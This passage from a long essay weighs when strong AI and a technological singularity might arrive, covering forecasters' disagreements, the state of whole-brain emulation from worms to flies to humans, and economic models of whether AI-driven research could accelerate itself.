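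Slow adoption so far does not mean that adoption will stay slow. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that *AI as Normal Technology* moves too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies. One difference is that electricity never learned to do an electrician's job. The disagreement may also be narrower than the title *AI as Normal Technology* suggests. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reads Narayanan as accepting that AI will gradually develop into something very much like AGI over the next few decades.

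Whether slow adoption delays strong AI depends on where AI can learn the skills it lacks. *Lab vs. Life* asks in its subtitle what would follow if AGI "Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower". If AI has to learn management by working in real companies, it cannot learn faster than companies let it in, so slow adoption will delay strong AI. If experiments in a data centre are enough, an intelligence explosion could happen while most offices are still learning to use earlier models. Narayanan recognises this exception. He thinks AI improving itself with no people in the loop could end human control, and that regulators should concentrate on preventing it.

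### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In April 2025, Patel published an interview with Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, that opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Full automation is if anything harder than AGI, so his forecast became at least 15 years earlier in about 19 months. Others also changed their minds that autumn. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

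The November figure comes from a conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that the two agreed on much more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at over 50.

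They differ mostly over what Erdil calls a "software-only singularity", in which the feedback loop runs through many tenfold improvements before it fades, even though the company's computing power stays fixed and its real-world data stays roughly fixed. Ten years of progress might then fit into six months. Erdil doesn't rule this out, but thinks there is too little evidence to consider it likely.

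Kokotajlo thinks such an acceleration will probably follow once AI research is fully automated. He accepts that current models have weaknesses, such as how much data they need to learn, but expects automated researchers to fix them fairly quickly. He therefore sees little reason to expect these weaknesses to cause a long delay.

Both men consider the gap between their probabilities fairly small, and Erdil's numbers bear this out. Suppose that an explosion before 2029 would bring full automation almost at once. Of the 50 percent he gives to full automation by the end of 2040, 20 points then fall before 2029, which leaves 30 for the following twelve years. Spread evenly, that is 2.5 points a year, so by the end of 2036 the total is

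20 + 8 × 2.5 = 40 percent.

If the early explosion has a 10 percent chance, the lower end of the range he gave in the conversation, the total is still about 37 percent. Strong AI is easier than full automation, so its probability should be higher still. The even spread is only an assumption, but a sceptic with a median of 2040 can hardly treat strong AI by 2036 as a remote possibility.

They also agree that the world needs a workable plan for AI in either case, and that antagonising China is a mistake if safety will require a global treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. They also disagree about how well future AI will treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice.

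Their predictions for 2027 are much further apart than their probabilities. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The games would test one of the missing abilities, since Patel counts how quickly people master a new game among their main advantages over current AI. But a model that needed far more practice than a person to win would still lack that ability.

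## How near a working brain model is

Nobody has yet built a working model of any animal's whole brain, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons. Neuroscientists can map the wiring of small brains completely, and a home computer can run a simplified model of a fly's nervous system faster than real time. But neuroscientists still know far too little about how each neuron behaves and how its connections change as the animal learns.

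### Wiring and rules

Whole brain emulation involves two jobs, one of which is to scan the brain's wiring. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, a step known as proofreading. The finished map of all the neurons and their connections is called a connectome.

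The other job is to find the rules by which neurons work, including how a neuron turns the signals it receives into the signals it sends and how experience strengthens or weakens its connections.

Without these rules, even a perfect connectome is not enough to simulate a brain's activity. Suppose neurons A and B connect to each other. If each excites the other, a single signal can keep both firing. If B inhibits A instead, the activity soon stops. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a connectome also gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength of each synapse, the delay in crossing it or the electrical properties of the neurons.

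How neurons learn is harder to work out than how they fire. A neuron fires within milliseconds, and physiologists have recorded this for decades. Learning changes synapses over hours or days, and the microscopes that can image every synapse in a brain work only on dead tissue, so nobody can compare all of a brain's synapses before and after it learns something. An emulation that reproduced firing but not learning might respond sensibly for a short time, but it would hardly count as strong AI because it could not learn a new job.

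Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a $1 million computer could run a human brain by 2019 if very simple model neurons were enough, by 2033 if the program had to model the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts, and by 2044 if it also had to include the cells' metabolism. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a review of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, still treats the level of detail needed as unresolved.

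Some researchers call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. A chatbot trained on someone's diary can imitate her style, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. An emulation of her would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

### From worm to human

The figures in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Asimov Press. In the latter, Max Schons, who led the review, estimates the cost of the remaining work.

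| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Leading simulation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All of it, in about ten animals | 136 neurons steering a virtual body | About $5 million for the first map, at $16,500 a neuron |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All of it | Whole brain, with simplified neurons | About $100 million for an emulation |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | One patch of visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons | $100 million or more for a map, $1 billion for an emulation |
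| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring | Tens of billions of dollars for an emulation |

The roundworm C. elegans is the best evidence that a map of a brain's wiring is not enough to produce a working model. Biologists published the worm's connectome, the map of its neural connections, in 1986 after 15 years of work. A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the animal since 2011. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm (2024), can make a virtual worm zigzag towards a chemical, but it does not cover the worm's other behaviour.

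One reason for the slow progress is that worm neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread between cells, which a wiring map does not record. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers switched on neurons with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict. Wiring also varies between worms more than biologists once assumed. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections.

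Mapping a brain's connections is getting much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that cuts the proofreading work by a factor of about 80, which would lower the proofreading cost to roughly $90 million to $260 million. Other groups can now expand brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and label each neuron with its own combination of coloured proteins. Schons now thinks that $100 million and five years could be enough to map a whole mouse brain.

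A human connectome is still far away. The largest mapped piece of human brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 16,000 cells, and people had proofread only 104 of them when the map was first released. At current speeds, imaging a whole brain would take about 30,000 electron microscopes ten years. Mapping it for $1 billion would allow about one cent per neuron, while proofreading a single rodent neuron currently costs about $1,000.

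### Why faster computers would not be enough

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that brain models are "severely data-constrained". The worm is the clearest example. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has, so for about forty years computing power has not been the main obstacle to a simple worm model.

Hardware isn't the limit for a fly either. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist's simulation of a fly's whole nervous system that runs at 1.46 times real speed on a gaming graphics card.

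Simulating a human brain with simple model neurons would take about 20,000 modern AI chips, mostly to hold and move the data. The largest AI data centre has enough power for about 35 times that many. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. A government or a large company could afford that, but it is far too expensive for the workforce of cheap copies that Hanson imagined.

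The missing data are mainly recordings of living brains, which researchers need to set each neuron's properties and to check whether the model behaves like the original. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons for a few minutes, because the worm bends and twists too much for software to follow every cell. In mice, researchers can record about a million of the 70 million neurons, but brain tissue scatters light, so they cannot make out individual cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down.

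Using recordings from 284 worms, an AI model could predict the worm's brain activity about 20 steps ahead, or less than 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolated from how the model's errors shrank as the data grew, and estimate that predicting 180 steps ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

For large brains, they propose that researchers study small animals in which both wiring and activity can be measured, learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and apply what they learn to scans of mouse and human brains. If this works, nobody will need to record every neuron in a living person. No one has yet shown that it works across a whole brain, and a fly's neurons may be a poor guide to a person's.

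### What the simulated flies can do

The most impressive brain model so far is of the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's whole brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals while the total slowly leaks away. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the total resets. All the neurons have the same threshold and leak rate. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, and is positive if the connection excites the receiving neuron and negative if it inhibits it.

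Shiu's team adjusted only that constant, choosing a value at which strong stimulation of the sugar-tasting neurons made the neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They then tested the model's 164 predictions against experiments on feeding and antenna cleaning, and 91 percent were right. This is strong evidence that wiring alone determines much of a fly's simpler behaviour.

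The model is still a long way from a working brain. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. It also leaves out most of the chemistry that makes a hungry fly behave differently from a full one, and its connections never change.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. Michael Andregg announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) and reported "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu's model had the same score without a body, so the figure probably does not measure how well the virtual fly behaves. In Eon's video the fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats.

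The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain model and back. A few of the model's output neurons control steering, speed, cleaning and feeding, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The leg movements come from a separate controller that engineers trained to imitate walking flies, and the team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. Eon Systems describes the simulated fly's vision as somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on the fly's behavior, and acknowledges that learning is largely missing.

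Researchers at the University of Washington responded to Eon with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, so lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model's brain is accurate. One reviewer objected that the worm's connectome may have contributed to the walking, since worms also move rhythmically and the network could have used that rhythm. Another noted that the team had not tested whether a randomly wired network would do as well. The comparison with Eon's model is not exact, because Eon set the links between brain and body by hand instead of training them, but in both models a trained component produces much of the walking.

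On September 3, 2026, the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners published a better map, which covers the complete central nervous system of a male fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. It has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a simulation can follow signals from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* ("The fruit-fly Matrix is here"), the map took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading. Two days after its publication, a graduate student had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to get a simulated fly flying in the video game Minecraft.

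Other programmers soon had the fly playing Doom and Beat Saber, a game about slicing blocks in time to music. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Some programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, and others had used a standard AI training method to adjust the connectome itself. In those projects, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point", because the training could have produced the behaviour without it.

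Such training is also very different from the way a fly learns. After a female rejects a male fly, he remembers it and changes how he courts. A model with fixed connections cannot do this, and training such a model to play a game does not show how the fly's synapses change.

This gap matters more for people than for flies. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and their wiring largely determines what flies do, while much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. A model without learning should therefore work best in an animal like the fly, so its success there is weak evidence that the same approach would work for a human brain.

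### Markram's ten years

In July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TED Global conference in Oxford that building a human brain was not impossible and could be done within ten years. He had founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, in 2005, with a supercomputer from IBM. He planned to begin with a column of about 10,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex, then work up to a whole rat brain and finally a human one.

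In 2013 the European Union began funding a much bigger version, the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Many neuroscientists thought a detailed simulation was premature, and in 2014 hundreds signed an open letter criticising the project and threatening a boycott. Markram lost control of it the following year, and the new leaders concentrated on tools for other researchers. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, roughly two-thirds of it from the EU. It produced detailed atlases of the human brain, computers with brain-inspired chips and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulated human brain.

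Blue Brain continued separately with Swiss funding until 2024. Its largest detailed model covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Fifteen years after Markram's speech, the model had about one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain.

The team built the model without a connectome. They filled a virtual block of tissue with realistically shaped neurons, connected them wherever their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the number of synapses matched measurements from real tissue. The resulting wiring is statistically similar to that of a rat's cortex, but it does not reproduce any actual rat's. The model's activity looked much like that of a living animal. But as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, many combinations of settings can produce similar activity, so the match does not show that the model produces it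 in the same way as a real brain.

Markram's forecast therefore failed for much the same reason that worm models have. He expected software to fill in what biologists had not measured, but a faster supercomputer could not supply that data.

### Large simulations that do very little

News reports often judge a brain simulation by its number of neurons. In 2007 they said that researchers from IBM and the University of Nevada had simulated "half a mouse brain". The researchers' supercomputer had taken ten seconds to simulate one second of activity in 8 million very simple neurons, each with up to 6,300 synapses. By current counts, a mouse's brain has about nine times as many neurons. More importantly, the simulated neurons were not wired like a mouse's, and the program could not do anything a mouse does.

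In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. The simulation used about 14,000 graphics chips and ran at around a hundredth of real speed. Asimov Press reports that the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, though such scans are far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have. After tuning, the simulation reproduced some features of brain scans and predicted how people rated emotional images, but it could not hold a conversation or solve a problem. Shiu's fly model has less than a five-hundred-thousandth as many neurons, but it is more informative about how a brain works because it uses a fly's actual wiring.

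### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing emulation of a mouse brain could follow in the 2030s and one of a human brain by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the end of the century.

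His human emulation would also be less useful than the one in Hanson's argument. Researchers would combine data from many brains, so the first emulation would probably not have any particular person's memories or skills. It would have to be educated, which would require the rules for learning.

The often-quoted forecast of a 50 percent chance of brain emulation by 2064 appears to come from Sandberg's working paper *Monte Carlo Model of Brain Emulation Development* (2014). Its model draws thousands of combinations of guesses about how much computing power an emulation would need, how quickly hardware would improve and when the neuroscience would be ready. Half of the resulting dates fell before about 2060. The forecast's main condition is that emulation eventually succeeds, which people who quote it tend to leave out. The date also depends on Sandberg's guesses, and running the model thousands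 of times does not make them more accurate.

Neuroscientists as a group are more pessimistic. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them in a study published in 2025, and the median dates for a working brain model were about 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Schons expects a fly model more than ten years before these neuroscientists expect a worm model. He has studied the recent advances in mapping more closely than most of them. But he also hopes to attract money and talent to the field, and Markram's record is a reason to discount forecasts from people in that position.

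Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money would probably help. But a large new programme would still have to build its microscopes, train its staff and emulate a mouse brain before it tried a human one. A human emulation by 2036 is therefore very unlikely unless AI speeds up the work enormously.

### Strong AI will probably come first

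Most people who doubt that strong AI is imminent still expect it before these dates. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, several years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If slower progress delayed strong AI until the 2060s, emulation might come first, but neither would then bring a singularity by 2036.

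AI already helps to build brain models by tracing neurons, correcting the tracings and writing simulation code, as the Minecraft fly shows. Strong AI could do much more, perhaps by working out which molecules matter or by designing experiments that measure several rules at once. Schons doubts that such gains would compound across the whole project, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Even with better planning, chemicals would still take time to soak into a brain.

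Even if strong AI made all the thinking instant, the physical work of emulating a human brain might take roughly a year. Researchers would still need two three-month rounds of experiments on living neurons, then three months to scan and test a mouse brain and three more to scan a human one. This assumes that nothing goes wrong and that the thousands of microscopes are ready when the work begins. A failed mouse test or a shortage of microscopes could easily extend the work to several years. If strong AI arrived in 2030, it could make a human emulation possible before 2036, but the emulation would come too late to have led to strong AI.

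A program that uses the brain's learning rules could arrive sooner, since it would need no scan of a human brain. Maps of fly and mouse brains may provide clues, but someone has to recognise the general method among the biological details, and nobody can say how close that is. Byrnes's range of 2030 to 2050 leaves some chance that this approach succeeds before strong AI arrives by another route. The difficulty of finding the learning rules of even a 300-neuron worm suggests that this chance is small, but engineers might need only the principle and could leave out most of the chemistry.

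## How fast a singularity could follow the first human-level AI

Strong AI could arrive well before 2036 without a singularity following by then. Good wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In their models, each generation of AI helps to build the next, but ideas get harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating only if that help grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Many technologies contribute to their own development without explosive progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, for example, that better computer chips run better tools for designing chips.

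### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Imagine that AI does all AI research, on a fixed number of chips. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the amount of research labour as

labour = computing power × efficiency.

If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. These researchers will finish the next doubling of efficiency sooner than the last if it takes less than twice as much work.

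Economists express this as the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research quadruples efficiency. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

To double efficiency, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Since there are now twice as many researchers, the time needed changes by a factor of

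2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

For r = 2 this is 1.41 ÷ 2 = 0.71, so each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the last. For r = 0.8 it is 2.38 ÷ 2 = 1.19, so each takes 19 percent more. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
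| Fourth | 2.1 | 4.2 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| Total for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 months | 38 months | 12 years |

At r = 2 the waits never add up to more than 21 months, however many doublings there are, much as in Yudkowsky's series. At r = 0.8 AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The middle column shows that a self-sustaining acceleration can still be fairly gentle. It reaches the thousandfold gain less than two years sooner than a steady doubling every six months, which would take five years.

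These figures assume that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in the same time. If the researchers partly duplicate one another's work, the figures in all three columns move closer to a steady six months.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the threshold for an explosion with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. More productive researchers can speed up progress without raising this number, so fast progress alone does not show that an explosion has begun. The number can also fall back below 1 if further improvements become harder to make. But if companies learn from one another's improvements, AI research as a whole can be above the threshold even when no single company is.

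### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI's efficiency on a fixed set of tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

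Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought, produced one with Daniel Eth and another with Thomas Houlden. Others come from Erdil and colleagues, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate by | Measured on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
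| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the ranges for r include values above and below 1, so the data are not enough to tell whether software progress would sustain its own acceleration. The answer depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which also made Cotra's forecast too late. MIRI's figure of 16-fold to 60-fold a year would put r between about 3 and 5 if it held for the most advanced systems, but it may not.

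These estimates concern how much work AI completes on tasks it can already do. Tadepalli argues that AI must also learn to do more kinds of task, because many weak researchers cannot always replace a good one. No number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If AI became more efficient without learning the remaining tasks, the people doing them would limit how fast research could go. If it learned them all without becoming more efficient, the company would have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

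Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its tests to estimate how fast AI is learning new tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. AI learned new tasks fast enough to sustain an explosion in 85 percent of the simulations and became efficient fast enough in 56 percent. Both happened in 49 percent.

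Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the historical data are too noisy. A firmer result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. METR's latest estimate is that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, faster than the 4.3 months Tadepalli used. This makes little difference here, because a longer time horizon does not let the same chips run more AI researchers.

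The loop could also become self-sustaining while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues tested for this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. They put r at roughly 1, so research effort has to roughly double for every 4.5 points gained, or rise by about 15 percent per point.

In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup. By then, its models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. Even if the whole fourfold gain was real, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, that is only 9 percent per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. Their calculation does not use METR's later assessment of Anthropic. In a summary for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

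### The need for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, which use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its products. More researchers with the same chips would have more ideas than they could test.

AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, even when AI helps them only slightly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

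For much larger increases in labour, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote, borrows a formula that economists use for factories:

speed of progress = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Computing and labour are measured as multiples of today's amounts, and ρ (rho) measures how well labour can replace computing. The further ρ is below zero, the worse labour is as a substitute. If labour grows a hundredfold while computing stays at 1 and ρ = −0.4, then 100^−0.4 is 0.158 and the speed is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.158)^−2.5 = 3.9 times today's. With ρ = −0.2, it is 6.0 times today's.

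| Substitutability | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.4 | 3.9 times as fast | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| ρ = −0.2 | 6.0 times as fast | 15 | 32 |
| ρ = 0 | 10 times as fast | 100 | no ceiling |

When ρ is 0, progress rises with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumed in her estimate of the speedup at Anthropic. A value of −0.4 comes from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. If that value also holds for AI research, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Progress would then slow again, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and the researchers could not go any faster.

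Davidson thinks the factory figure greatly overstates the brake. The economists who estimated ρ studied cases in which the ratio of workers to machinery varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands. They also looked at adding more workers, not smarter ones. Eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Over long periods, businesses also find ways to use whatever they have plenty of, which brings ρ closer to zero. This takes people years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

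Davidson also argues that the number of experiments isn't fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that better algorithms don't reduce the computing power these need. Davidson replies that algorithms have kept improving even though researchers can run far fewer experiments of that size than ten years ago, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips.

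This is good evidence against a severe shortage of large experiments, but it doesn't show what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing. Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited computing power would hardly slow an intelligence explosion until its later stages.

That conclusion also depends on the two halves in the formula, which treat labour and computing as equally important today. If companies spend sensibly, an input's share of the cost is a better guide to its importance. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Giving computing the other two-thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 8, and a hundredfold rise in labour then speeds progress up only threefold. Limited computing could therefore slow progress early on even if Davidson is right about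 ρ.

Direct evidence from AI companies has not settled the matter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated in one version that labour could easily replace computing, and in the other that it could hardly do so.

### Training, factories and politics

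A better algorithm usually helps with research only after a company has trained a new model with it, which can take months. Ord calls the time taken by each round of this feedback loop the "generation time". He proves that progress in such steps can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, progress will not approach infinity by a fixed date, however large the gains per generation.

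If each generation of AI takes at least three months to train and doubles efficiency, efficiency grows at most 16-fold a year, compared with about threefold recently. That is only about 2.5 times as fast, since ten years of growth at the old rate would take four at the new one. For software to progress ten times as fast as it does now, each three-month generation would have to be about 16 times as efficient as the one before. A minimum training time therefore rules out infinite speed, but rules out very rapid change only if the gains per generation are modest.

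An AI agent can improve itself without retraining by taking a few seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, by contrast, could take decades. Ord thinks progress would probably accelerate until the time between generations could get no shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

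Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes three kinds of progress that can each form a feedback loop: improving software, designing better chips and building more chips. Forethought estimates about a 50 percent chance that better software alone could sustain an acceleration, compared with about 65 percent for better chip designs and about 80 percent for chip production. Chip production is the most likely to keep accelerating, but it is also among the slowest to start because it requires building factories.

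*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops and adds an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, AI automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. If a real economy took the full six years, AI would have to automate all software research by the end of 2030 to bring a singularity by the end of 2036. If AI automated it only in 2034, a singularity by the end of 2036 would have to come almost entirely from better software.

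An intelligence explosion could also stay confined to AI research and a few similar fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid gains to come first where a computer can check the answers, as in software and mathematics. AI might then quickly design more efficient AI while improving slowly at work that depends on scarce data or messy physical experiments. This would fit Good's description of machines designing better machines, but it would not greatly speed up technology as a whole.

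Governments could deliberately slow the process. The measures Ord lists are limits on how much AI may improve each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels of ability, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. Local opposition already affects the supply of computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. None of the estimates of r accounts for political resistance, which might grow quickly once people could see an explosion under way.

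### If the new researchers were copied minds

An accurate emulation of a good AI researcher could do every research task the original could, including those that require judgement. It would therefore immediately meet Tadepalli's requirement about kinds of task. The main difficulty would be the number of researchers.

An emulation would need about 20,000 chips, so even a data centre as large as Colossus 2 could run only about 35, with no chips left for experiments. Todd estimates that a single H100 chip can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so the same data centre could run about seven million. Today's AI would therefore begin the loop with far more workers than emulation would, though they are much less capable than a good researcher and lack some human abilities, all of which an emulation would have.

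Running 3,500 emulations instead of 35 on the same chips would require software 100 times as efficient, or nearly seven doublings in efficiency. Some of these doublings might come easily, because the first emulation would probably include biological detail that did not matter. But learning which details matter could require experiments on living neurons, which faster computers cannot speed up. The published values of r come from chess programs, computer vision and language models, so they are a poor guide to how quickly emulations would become more efficient.

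Emulations would have a shorter generation time because engineers could move the same mind to more efficient software without retraining it, although they would have to check that it still worked. But copies of one person would tend to think alike, so they would probably duplicate one another's work more than a varied group of people would.

Until the software improved, the surest way to get more emulations would be to make more chips. A feedback loop based on emulations might therefore start in chip factories, as in Hanson's emulation economy, whereas one based on today's AI can start with software. Ord calls growth in the number of AI workers a "labour explosion", to distinguish it from an increase in intelligence, and the term fits emulations well.

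### What would count as a singularity

In the survey version of a singularity, all technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. The efficiency of AI software has recently grown about threefold a year, so at ten times that pace it would grow about 59,000-fold (3^10) in a year. Davidson sets a similar standard for a software explosion, requiring "effective compute" to grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is far below either standard.

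Some measures could rise without limit even without a singularity. Ord's example is the average time a machine works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite once the machine is perfectly reliable. METR's time horizon is similar. An infinite horizon would mean that AI never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. A convincing case for a singularity would also need evidence from outside AI, such as new materials or medicines reaching use many times faster than before.

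Published estimates are hard to compare, partly because writers keep inventing terms. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that most names for these ideas appear in only one publication. The estimates below answer related but different questions.

| Forecaster or model | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Better software alone sustains an acceleration | About 50% |
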